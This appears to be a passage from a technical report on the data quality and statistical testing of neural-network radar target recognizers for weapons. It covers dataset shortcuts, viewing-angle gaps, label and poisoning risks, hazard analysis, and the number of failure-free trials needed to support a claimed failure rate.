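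The Air Force does not appear to have published further details of the test, such as the model's name or the number of pictures. A 2026 article carried by Air Force Times repeats the account without new details. It describes the 25 percent as a result "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test. The article also cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, on Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting platform. Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's figure was under 30 percent.

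Simpson's account is good evidence that a model's confidence doesn't show when its training data are irrelevant. A relevance check might have caught the problem before anyone ran the model, since the sensor and angle of each picture are usually recorded. But the account contains little information about how much a new angle reduces accuracy.

### Viewing angles and missing vehicles

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured the effect of angle separately. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines many pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite into a picture of the ground, by day or night. ATRNet-STAR is a public set of these pictures, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle at four depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down). Shaya trained each network on 230 pictures of every vehicle and tested it at angles missing from its training data.

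| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent on other pictures from that angle. Spreading the same 230 pictures over more angles did not help. At a gap of 15°, accuracy was 57.9 percent with one training angle and 56.3 percent with three. Shaya did not test whether more angles would help if each had plenty of pictures.

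A second experiment is closer to the military problem. The training data included pictures at the test angle for 30 of the vehicles but not for the other ten. Each vehicle was, in turn, one of those ten.

| Training angle of the missing vehicles and test angle | Accuracy if no vehicle has pictures at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten if only they lack them | Their pictures labeled as one of the other 30 |
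|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Adding pictures of the other vehicles made the network worse at recognizing the missing ones. It seems to learn that anything that appears to be viewed from a steep angle must be one of the vehicles it was trained on at that angle. Shaya calls the resulting errors confident, but the published results give only label counts, not confidence scores.

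Military data often have gaps of this kind. Defense One points out that the armed forces may have many overhead pictures but very few from other angles, and that foreign missiles are much harder to photograph than pedestrians. The most dangerous gaps involve things nobody should attack. If a dataset shows enemy missile launchers from every angle but local fire engines only from above, the network may label a fire engine seen from a low angle as a launcher. A count of pictures per angle across all vehicles would not show this gap, so the program needs a count for each type of vehicle at each angle.

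*Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) recommends that contracts require tables of missing and sparse classes. Nagy, a Navy research engineer, also points out that if the training set contained every input the function would ever receive, ordinary code could handle the task without a network. Any network worth using therefore has incomplete training data, and the weapons program has to decide which gaps it can accept.

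If the training data has a gap, one option is to restrict the weapon's use. The angle of a weapon's own radar is usually known. Shaya suggests calculating, for each vehicle the picture might show, how far that angle is from the closest angle in the training pictures of that vehicle, and sending the picture to an analyst if the difference is large. For a weapon with no analyst available, the equivalent would be to hold fire.

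### Backgrounds in the MSTAR images

The best-known dataset in this field, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), has a fault much like the one in the example with grass and sand. The Air Force Research Laboratory, DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced it in 1995 and 1996, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). Its standard test uses ten vehicles, including tanks, troop carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Developers train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on 3,203 taken at 15°. Networks have scored about 99 percent on this test for years.

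The training and test pictures show the same ground. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that a model may use the ground to tell the vehicles apart. Researchers had warned about the ground by 2005. The 2022 paper adds that the vehicles also face almost the same directions in both sets.

Shaya repeated the test with a modern image network and three versions of each picture. One version replaced the vehicle with a blank square of 96 by 96 pixels, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Another kept only a square around the vehicle. Shaya trained and tested a separate network on each version three times, and did the same with ATRNet-STAR.

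| Test | Whole picture | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

A network can thus identify nearly three quarters of the MSTAR pictures from the ground alone. A network trained on whole pictures, however, could still rely on the vehicle instead. Belloni and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment, which Shaya cites. Removing the ground from the test pictures lowered a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 percent to 33 percent, and removing the vehicle instead lowered it to 27 percent. Part of both drops may come from the blank areas, which were absent from the training pictures. Attribution maps also pointed to the ground for most of the vehicles.

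The new scenes give the clearest evidence that the background does harm, because removing it there raised the network's accuracy by 8 percentage points. But the background explains only a small part of the failure, since accuracy on whole pictures fell from 96.8 percent in the training scenes to 22.8 percent in the new ones.

One reason may be that the ground also changes the radar image of the vehicle. Radar waves bounce between the vehicle and the ground before returning to the aircraft. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, simulated these reflections for different ground surfaces and found that ignoring their variety could lower a recognizer's accuracy by more than 4 points. Cutting the vehicle out of its background doesn't remove this effect, so a developer has to collect or simulate images of the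 vehicle on several kinds of ground.

Training on more radar data did not eliminate the shortcut either. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 other radar pictures. It matched the photograph-trained network on the standard test with whole MSTAR pictures, at 99.1 percent, but scored 79.2 percent on the background alone, a difference that the standard test does not measure.

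The check takes only one extra training run, on pictures with the vehicles blanked out. MSTAR would exceed the 5-point limit in the table of properties by 58 points. A developer whose data failed could photograph each vehicle at several sites or paste vehicles onto other backgrounds.

### Simulated images and the SAMPLE dataset

When nobody can photograph enemy equipment, developers simulate pictures of it. A program calculates how a radar pulse would reflect from a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle. The Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) dataset in 2019 to find out how well networks trained on such pictures recognize real ones. The public part of the dataset has about 1,300 pairs, each with a measured and a simulated picture of the same vehicle at the same angle.

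According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the developers used photographs from the original radar flights to set every door and hatch of each computer model in the right position. They tried to make the simulation as realistic as possible, and these details mattered because the radar's wavelength is only about 3 centimeters. Networks trained on measured pictures had near-perfect accuracy, but a network trained only on simulated pictures had a "dramatic performance hit" on measured ones.

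*Soft Segmented Randomization* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for eight networks, four of which appear below. All eight were trained on simulated images at 14° to 16° and tested on measured images at 17°.

| Network | Simulated pictures unchanged | With strong random noise | With noise and randomized ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 36.2% | 55.9% | 93.0% |
| VGG-16 | 39.8% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
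| ResNet18 | 52.5% | 61.8% | 94.7% |
| AM-CNN, designed for radar | 79.1% | 79.9% | 94.4% |

Their method randomly varies the brightness and graininess of the simulated ground so the network can't rely on it. This closed most of the gap without using any measured images for training. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, had already reported more than 95 percent accuracy on SAMPLE by combining several such techniques.

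These results come from favorable conditions. SAMPLE covers only 70° of the full circle around each vehicle, and each class has a single vehicle, whose hatches the developers had matched by hand. Camus and colleagues report that the 95 percent dropped to 66 percent in a slightly less favorable setting. Kim, Jang and colleagues tried five noise levels and kept the best. If they chose it using the measured test pictures, those pictures had already influenced the training.

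Camus and colleagues, of the French company Scalian and the French defense ministry, made the task more realistic by using one ready-made model of each MSTAR vehicle from the internet, without adjusting it to match the real vehicle. Their recognizer reached 86 percent accuracy on measured MSTAR pictures when trained on 21,600 simulated pictures, and 87 percent when trained on 648,000 pictures covering 30 variants of the ground.

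The 87 percent is still about 12 points below the usual score for networks trained on measured MSTAR pictures, but the comparison is unfair because only those networks can use the ground that the training and test pictures share. The lower score may well be the better estimate of how often such a recognizer would be right somewhere else, although it would be far too low for the delivery robot's seeker.

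A program that relies on simulated training data should keep measured radar images for the test. If nobody has measured the target vehicle, the program could use one of its own vehicles as a stand-in to estimate how much accuracy is lost by training on simulated images. Engineers would build a computer model of the stand-in from a few photographs, as they would for a foreign vehicle, then train on simulated images and test on measured ones. They could also add deliberate errors to the model's shape, an approach tried in *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* to represent incomplete intelligence about a target.

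### Disputed and outdated labels

MSTAR's labels are reliable because the people who collected the pictures knew which vehicle they were looking at. This is rarely known for pictures from a war, so analysts have to judge what each picture shows. Analysts were 84 percent accurate in the Maven figures, which suggests how hard this can be, though people who label training data may have more time.

A common remedy is to have two analysts label each picture. Suppose there are two possible labels and each analyst is right 84 percent of the time, independently of the other. The results would be

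both right: 0.84 × 0.84 = 70.6%

both wrong: 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6%

disagree: 26.9%

Of the pictures that both people label the same way, 3.5 percent (2.6 out of 73.1) would still have the wrong label. The true figure would probably be higher, because a blurred or camouflaged vehicle tends to mislead both.

Dropping the disputed pictures from the test set would remove about a quarter of the pictures, probably the hardest ones, and make the network look more accurate than it is. A third analyst or other evidence, such as a photograph taken on the ground, can settle some of the labels. The program can list the rest separately and report how the network labels them.

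Wrong labels do more damage in test data than in training data. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) presents a training method designed to tolerate them, but no training method can correct the labels in a test set. If 1 percent of the non-targets in the seeker's test images are labeled as targets, even a perfect seeker will be scored as wrong on them, and the program can't show that the seeker meets an error limit of 0.1 percent. Label errors in a test set therefore have to be rarer than the failures the test is meant to measure.

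A correct label can also become wrong later. In February 2026, a US missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, next to a naval compound that had once included the school's site. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school, according to Air Force Times. That record was on a target list, but a training image of the building labeled "military" would have gone out of date in the same way. Each label therefore needs a date, and labels for things whose use can change also need an expiry date.

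### Test pictures that resemble training pictures

A test measures how a network handles new pictures only if the test pictures are new, which is hard to ensure with video. A drone that circles a truck for ten seconds, filming at 30 frames a second, produces 300 nearly identical pictures. If a developer randomly puts 80 percent of them in the training set and the rest in the test set, the chance that both neighbors of a test frame are in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The other 96 percent of test frames have a training picture taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later, so a network could pass the test by memorizing its training pictures.

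Radar pictures taken from neighboring directions are also near-duplicates, so Shaya avoided random splits. But ATRNet-STAR's official split for its standard test is random. The 90.8 percent for whole pictures and the 63.3 percent for backgrounds come from that split, so near-duplicates may have raised them. The results for new scenes and new angles don't have this problem.

ATRNet-STAR's reported total of 194,324 images includes each radar image twice, in two coordinate systems. Randomly splitting the pooled files would therefore put many of the same images in both the training and test sets.

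The remedy is to split the data by event instead of by picture. All frames from one flight go into the same set, and preferably all pictures of one individual vehicle or one site do too. SAMPLE can't be split by vehicle, because the tank in its test pictures is the same tank as in its training pictures, down to the serial number. A high score could mean that the network recognizes the type of tank, or only that one tank's dents and equipment. MSTAR is better for two of its ten classes, because it has three variants of each.

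For rare enemy equipment, splitting by vehicle may be impossible. If a program has pictures of only two launchers of a given type, it can train on one and test on the other, then swap them. But two vehicles are very weak evidence about the rest of the enemy's stock, however many pictures the program has of each.

Test data can also lose its independence through repeated use. A developer who tests ten versions of a network on the same pictures and keeps the best has used those pictures to choose the weights. Nagy asks programs to state whether an outside source will review the training, validation and test data. That source could also hold the final test set and release only the results.

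### Provenance, secrecy and poisoning

A picture's provenance record lists the sensor that took it, the sensor's settings, the flight, the person who labeled it, and any cropping or brightening. Engineers need this record for most of the other checks. For instance, they can't split pictures by flight if nobody recorded the flight.

Much of the best imagery of enemy equipment is secret, which makes these records harder to share. Even SAMPLE has a public part and a full version for US government employees and contractors. An agency may supply a picture but withhold the satellite's viewing angle, since the angle could reveal what the satellite can do, and the program then can't check the picture's relevance. As a compromise, a cleared reviewer could run the checks where the records are kept and give the safety board the counts without the sources. The board would have to trust that reviewer,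 as it already trusts people who inspect secret code.

The record also has to cover data the program never handled. Shaya started from networks that other people had already trained on everyday photographs or radar images, which is common practice. Tracing all 68,091 images in the ATRNet-STAR training set would reveal nothing about the photographs used in that earlier training.

Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a network learns. An attacker might add pictures of launchers with a small mark painted on the roof and label them as trucks, so that the network later mistakes real launchers with that mark for trucks. In a set the size of ATRNet-STAR's, 68 such pictures would make up 0.1 percent. Relabeling a random 1 percent of the set, or 681 pictures, would catch fewer than one of them on average. An attacker can also make changes too small to see in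 correctly labeled pictures, and no labeler would catch those.

Checksums only partly protect training and test data from poisoning. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and a good one will almost certainly differ if anyone changes the file. A matching checksum shows that a picture hasn't changed since someone recorded the checksum, but a picture that was poisoned before then will still pass.

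With weapons, the enemy can even poison the data without touching a computer, because the pictures show the enemy's own vehicles. An army that expected its rival to train on satellite images could park its launchers beside a particular kind of shed for years, then move them elsewhere when war began. The labels and checksums would all be correct, so only the background test might expose the trick. That test works better if the program has pictures from several places and years.

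### Hazard analysis applied to a dataset

Safety engineers already know that wrong data can cause accidents in systems without machine learning. *Data Safety Guidance* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2025) lists dozens of incidents in which data may have played a part. One is the 2015 crash of an A400M transport aircraft in Spain, after calibration data had gone missing from three of its engines. Under the guidance, engineers analyze data separately from software and hardware. They establish the context, then identify, analyze, evaluate and treat the risks from data.

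In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, Green (2023), a US Navy safety engineer speaking in a personal capacity, named several new analyses that data assurance would require, including a data hazard assessment and a data failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). An FMEA lists the ways each part of a system can fail and traces the consequences, but Green did not explain how to do one for data. The slides place the first look at the dataset in the preliminary hazard analysis, early enough for safety engineers to influence what data the program collects.

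A data FMEA for a radar recognizer might include these rows. The examples are invented.

| Failure in the data | Likely cause | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures of local fire engines | Analysts collected only military vehicles | The network labels a fire engine as a launcher | List civilian vehicles in the data requirements |
| Launchers appear only at airfields | Airfields are easy to watch | The network treats any truck at an airfield as a launcher | Test on backgrounds alone; add other sites |
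| Decoys carry the label "launcher" | Analysts could not tell them apart | The network learns to attack decoys and whatever resembles them | Settle disputed labels with a second source |
| Pictures predate new camouflage | Nobody reviewed the set after the enemy changed its practice | The network misses or mislabels targets | Set an expiry date |

The second and third columns connect the dataset to hazards that the program already tracks. The program can then use the severity of each effect to decide how much work to do on each row. Labeling a fire engine as a launcher could kill the fire engine's crew, so the first row should be part of the LOR-1 work if the network fires without confirmation. Missing a camouflaged launcher is mainly a military failure, unless the weapon is protecting someone.

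An FMEA and the list of parameters in an operational design domain include only what someone thought of. People who know the data can help. Green mentions a 2023 proposal for safety engineers to analyze datasets together with the data science team, whose members may know, for example, that all the winter pictures came from one airfield.

### Tools and standards in 2026

DataEval, an open-source library funded by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, can do part of this work. It looks for exact and near-duplicate images, flags unusual ones, checks for differences between two datasets, and measures how strongly labels depend on recorded factors such as location or time of day.

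A standard way to measure that dependence is mutual information:

I = sum over all pairs of p(c, g) × log₂[p(c, g) ÷ (p(c) × p(g))]

where c is the class, g is the factor and p is the share of pictures. Suppose half of a set's pictures show tanks and half show trucks. If 90 percent of the tanks are on grass and 90 percent of the trucks are on sand, I is 0.53 bits. It would be 0 if the ground were unrelated to the vehicle and 1 if the ground gave the vehicle away completely. Here, a network that looked only at the ground would be right 90 percent of the time.

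This calculation needs no training run, but it works only for factors that someone recorded. MSTAR's images were all taken on similar ground, so a "terrain" column might have contained the same word throughout and scored 0. The network trained on backgrounds detected unrecorded differences, so a program should use both methods.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series of general standards, published in 2024 and 2025, covers data quality for machine learning. It defines measures for qualities such as balance, relevance and representativeness, and describes how an organization should manage them. Each organization sets its own thresholds for acceptable quality.

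US weapon safety standards have not yet filled that gap. Nagy wrote in 2022 that there was no official guidance on the quality or quantity of training data. MIL-STD-882E has none either, though Green reported in 2023 that possible updates included a safety data management plan. A program using the seven checks in 2026 would have to write them into its tailored task table and defend each number to the review board. The limit of 30 scenes per condition would be hard to defend because no standard connects the amount of data to the severity of a mishap.

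## Statistical testing and the failure rates it can show

Statistical testing means running a network on a random sample of the situations it will encounter in use, counting its failures, and calculating how high its true failure rate could be. This revives the idea of estimating failure rates for weapon software. The Department of Defense abandoned that idea and adopted level of rigor because it held that engineers could not estimate failure rates for software as they do for hardware.

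Under MIL-STD-882E, a risk assessment for software "cannot rely solely" on severity and probability, but a measured failure rate can still be one piece of evidence. For hazards in general, representative numerical data are preferable to qualitative judgment when a program has them.

### What neural networks change

Networks fail often enough for testers to count the failures. The National Academies report significant error rates in components built with machine learning, partly because sensor data is incomplete and partly because learning is statistical. A network with a 1 percent error rate will usually fail at least once within a few hundred tests, while a carefully reviewed program may run for years before its first failure. Testers can also run thousands of stored images through a network in minutes. Since proofs don't scale to large networks, the Academies conclude that verification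 has to rely on testing.

A frozen network, like an ordinary program, repeats its mistakes whenever it receives the same input. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the only randomness in software failures comes from the environment that supplies the inputs.

A failure rate therefore applies to a network under a particular operational profile, which lists the situations the weapon will meet and how often it will meet each one. The rate can change when the profile does, even if the weights stay the same. A new weapon has no historical record of its profile, so that part of the department's objection still holds.

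### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a network fails in a share p of encounters, and the test encounters are independent of one another. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence need this chance to be at most 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

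For p = 0.01 this is 2.996 ÷ 0.01005, or 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure. For small p the required number is close to 3 ÷ p.

Appendix A of MIL-STD-882E offers example limits for the probability levels in the hardware risk matrix. The table combines them with the formula.

| Level | Mishap probability below | Clean trials needed | Risk if the mishap is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
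| Probable | 0.1 | 29 | High |
| Occasional | 0.01 | 299 | High |
| Remote | 0.001 | 2,995 | Serious |
| Improbable | 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | Medium |

The first 299 clean trials don't lower the risk level. Lowering it from high to serious takes about 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it one more level takes about 3 million.

No program can fire that many weapons. At a hypothetical price of $1 million a shot, 2,995 firings would cost about $3 billion. A program that fires 20 shots without a failure has shown only that the failure rate is below 14 percent, which does not rule out the worst level, "frequent". Most of the trials would have to be captive-carry flights, in which an aircraft carries the seeker past targets without launching it, or tests on recorded pictures. Those trials can show how well the network recognizes targets, but not how the whole weapon behaves after launch.

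The same arithmetic has discouraged people who want to test self-driving cars on the road. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers.

The rate also needs a denominator, which the appendix lets the program choose. It may be one missile firing, one flight hour or the life of one item. A missile flies only once, so its rate per firing is the same as its rate per life. But a delivery robot that makes 100 deliveries in its life, with a 0.001 chance of a mishap in each, has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one mishap. Its mishap risk is "probable" when measured over its life but on the border between "occasional" and "remote" when measured per delivery. A review board should therefore ask which denominator the program chose before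 it considers the rate.

A network can meet the requirement and still fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a failure rate of about one twenty-eighth of the limit. Testers can allow one failure if they decide to do so beforehand and run about 4,740 trials.

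Measured rates also need an upper confidence bound. In the invented traceability example, the seeker accepted 14 strangers in 20,000 encounters, or 0.07 percent, against a limit of 0.1 percent. But at the same level of confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.11 percent. Showing that the seeker met the limit would have required 12 or fewer acceptances.

### Many frames from few flights

The formula assumes independent trials, but frames from one flight are not independent. A seeker that recognizes a truck in one frame will probably recognize it in the next.

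Suppose a program records 100 flights of 30 frames each, and the correlation between the results for two frames of the same flight is 0.5. Statisticians divide the number of frames by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (frames per flight − 1) × correlation = 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5

The 3,000 frames are then equivalent to about 194 independent trials. With no failures, the program can claim a failure rate below about 1.5 percent, whereas 3,000 independent trials would support a claim of 0.1 percent. Longer recordings would hardly help, because with this correlation even unlimited frames from 100 flights are equivalent to at most 200 independent trials.

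Testers can't calculate the correlation between failures from a test that had none. They could estimate it from the network's scores or from the failures of an earlier version. The cautious choice is to count each flight as one trial, but even that may overstate the number of independent trials if all 100 flights passed over the same three trucks.

Correlation between errors also affects how often a given error rate per frame will misdirect the weapon. Suppose the robot looks at a stranger in 200 frames, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong match, and one wrong match is enough to misdirect it. The robot is misdirected in 18 percent of encounters if the errors are independent, but in 0.1 percent if they always occur together. Testers avoid this uncertainty by treating each encounter as one trial and running the complete software, including any rule that combines frames.

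### A different mix of conditions

Suppose the seeker fails in 0.5 percent of encounters by day and 10 percent at dusk. If 95 percent of the test encounters take place by day, the average is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.975%

and the program reports a rate of about 1 percent. If half of the real missions take place at dusk, the rate is 5.25 percent. The network, the test set and the arithmetic are all sound, and a larger sample with the same mix would only make the wrong figure more precise.

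A neural network's error rate is especially likely to change when the mix of cases changes. Training usually lowers the average error, which tends to improve results on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so the error rate rises if the rare cases become common. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used on a different mix of patients, such as veterans. With a weapon, the enemy can choose the mix, and an army that notices the seeker performs poorly at dusk will move its vehicles then.

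The program can protect itself by setting a separate limit on the failure rate for each condition. With 299 clean encounters by day and 299 at dusk, it can claim a failure rate below 1 percent for any mix of the two. A network that fails 1 percent of the time or more in either condition has at most a 5 percent chance of passing both tests. The number of clean encounters required grows with the number of conditions, and the 5,184 combinations in the seeker's operational design domain would require about 1.55 million.

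An intermediate approach is to define a range of plausible profiles and meet the limit for all of them. The National Academies recommend building public datasets that give a severity for each scenario, so that researchers can train networks to keep harm multiplied by probability below a tolerance for every profile in the range. If the program can justify assuming that dusk will never account for more than 20 percent of missions, the worst average failure rate in the example is 2.4 percent. The program would then have to forbid any dusk missions beyond that share.

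### Testing each new version on the same set

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a network, all with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and tests each on the same 299 encounters. Any one version has a 5 percent chance of passing without a failure. If the versions fail on different encounters, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The developer submits the version that passed, with a report claiming 95 percent confidence. Every line of the report can be true even though the version passed by luck.

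The effect is smaller when the ten versions are similar, because they will share many of their failures. It gets larger if the developer studies the failed pictures and collects similar ones for training. That is good engineering, but it gradually turns the test set into training data.

A new sealed set for every version would solve the problem but require many more encounters. Dividing the 5 percent among the attempts requires fewer. For ten attempts, each version has to pass at 0.5 percent, which takes 528 clean trials instead of 299. One set of 528 encounters can serve all ten versions, but only if an outside tester keeps it and tells the developer nothing except "pass" or "fail". The program also has to fix the number of attempts in advance.

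It is uncertain how much harm reusing a test set does in practice. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) reports how networks performed on a fresh test set for ImageNet, a photograph collection that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks that had done best on the old set generally did best on the new one. The researchers concluded that the drop came from slightly harder pictures, not from reuse. That is reassuring about reuse, but accuracy fell even though they had followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could. A weapon program that assembled a second test set could therefore easily get a different failure rate.

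### The limits set out in 1993

Butler and Finelli addressed a much stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester running a single copy would wait on average 1.14 million years for the first failure, and one running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. They considered two ways around this.

Reliability growth models predict a corrected program's failure rate from how the rate fell as testers removed earlier bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98 percent after the first correction and 0.08 percent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. A developer who plots a network's error rate against successive versions and extends the curve beyond the measured rates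 relies on the same kind of prediction.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and combine their outputs by voting. If two networks each fail once in 1,000 encounters and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million, and the program would need only about 3,000 trials of each. But the program can't assume independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions, tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would allow. Two networks trained on similar pictures have even more in common than separately written programs do, and the same mist would probably confuse both. To verify a joint failure rate of one in a million directly, the program would still need 3 million trials.

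Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They argued that the most demanding requirements often lie at or beyond the limits of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A calculation from their paper shows why. If nothing but the test is known about a system, and it has run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

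t ÷ (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 1 percent chance of running another 100,000. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

These results are less discouraging for weapons than for airliners. The target failure rate for a single firing is one in a thousand or one in a million, not one in a billion, and a weapon may only ever make one important decision. Butler and Finelli accept that a slow system becomes testable if testers can run it much faster than real time. They calculated the expected test time for the one-in-a-billion requirement when each test takes a tenth of a second.

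| Inputs the system receives in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They left such systems out of their argument because few run in real time. A computer could process 3 million recorded encounters in about 83 hours, at a tenth of a second each. Collecting the encounters is the difficult part. Someone also has to determine the right answer for each, which would take one person about 25 working years at one minute per encounter.

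According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest level, but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. By contrast, none of the Implementation Guide's test tasks, TP-1 to TP-22, includes estimating a failure rate.

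In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that doing so helps show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the British test for accepting them. He conceded that it would not be practical in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. A development program that only follows the standard may therefore miss an opportunity to measure and reduce a risk.

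### What simulation can add

Simulation removes the cost of firing, and the Guide already has requirements for it. At LOR-2 and LOR-1, TP-20 requires the program to have its models and simulations accredited under a Pentagon instruction, and TP-21 requires the program to validate them against actual hardware and data. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities wrote both tasks for conventional software, but the tasks apply as written to a simulated scene for a neural network. They matter more for a network because it may react to details of a simulated image that no engineer notices.

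Three million clean simulated runs show that the failure rate in the simulator is below one in a million. The rate for the real weapon satisfies

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of encounters where only the real weapon fails

Estimating the last term requires real encounters, each paired with a simulation of the same encounter. If 299 pairs include none in which only the real weapon fails, the share of encounters with that outcome is below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The real failure rate is then below about 1 percent. Observing 299 real encounters without a failure would have shown the same thing without a simulator, so by this strict accounting the 3 million simulated runs add nothing.

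Comparing the network's scores on real and simulated scenes can justify more trust in a simulator than comparing only passes and failures. If the scores for a real truck and its simulated twin never differ by more than 0.02 across several hundred pairs, and the simulated score is always at least 0.2 away from the threshold, it is reasonable to trust the simulator for failure rates well below 1 percent. But this assumes that the difference stays small in scenes nobody has paired, and the SAMPLE radar experiments give evidence against assuming that. An ordinary image network trained on simulated pictures identified only 36 percent of the measured ones.

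The case for simulation is stronger when it is used to find failures. If the network fails on a simulated scene, the program can test that scene in the real world, and it loses little if the failure turns out to be an artifact of the simulator. SMIRK's two simulated collisions were useful in this way.

### Prior evidence

Bayesian methods combine test results with what the engineers believed before the test. Suppose a review board thinks that a network's true failure rate is either 0.0001, which would be acceptable, or 0.001, which would not. After n clean trials, the odds are

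odds of "acceptable" = prior odds × (0.9999 ÷ 0.999)ⁿ

The number of trials needed to make the board 95 percent sure depends heavily on where it started.

| Belief before testing that the network is acceptable | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 99% | 0 |

A board that starts out 90 percent confident that the network meets the failure-rate requirement can skip about three quarters of the trials, and one that starts at 99 percent can skip them all. This is dangerous unless the board has good evidence for its initial confidence, and a program's confidence in its own network is poor evidence.

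The best source for the prior would be the track record of earlier networks. If 50 had gone through the same data assurance and tests, and 45 had proved acceptable in service, a prior of 90 percent would be easy to defend. Weapon programs have far fewer comparable networks than that. But boards already make this kind of judgment when they accept 20 clean shots as sufficient, and writing the prior down at least lets someone challenge it.

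### Oversampling rare conditions

Importance sampling tests rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur, then corrects for it. Each failure in the test gets a weight:

weight = share of the situation in use ÷ share of the situation in the test

Suppose testers run 1,000 encounters by day and 1,000 at dusk, and record 5 and 100 failures. Dusk makes up half of the test but only 5 percent of use, so its weight is 0.1, and the weight for daytime is 1.9. The estimate is

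(5 × 1.9 + 100 × 0.1) ÷ 2,000 = 0.975%

This matches the rate for the 95/5 mix, and the testers learned far more about dusk than they would have from the 100 dusk encounters in an ordinary sample of 2,000. If the profile changes, they only have to recalculate the weights.

Staging encounters helps most when the situation being tested is very rare. Suppose the seeker fails only when a look-alike stands in rain at dusk, which happens once in 10,000 encounters, and that it fails in 20 percent of those encounters. The overall failure rate is then 2 in 100,000. Testers who stage 1,000 such encounters can estimate that rate to within about 12 percent, while an ordinary random sample would need about 12.5 million encounters for the same precision.

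Studies of self-driving cars report reductions of this size. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*, simulated drivers cutting in front of an automated car and reduced the driving needed by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the surrounding simulated traffic to create dangerous situations and reported a reduction by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

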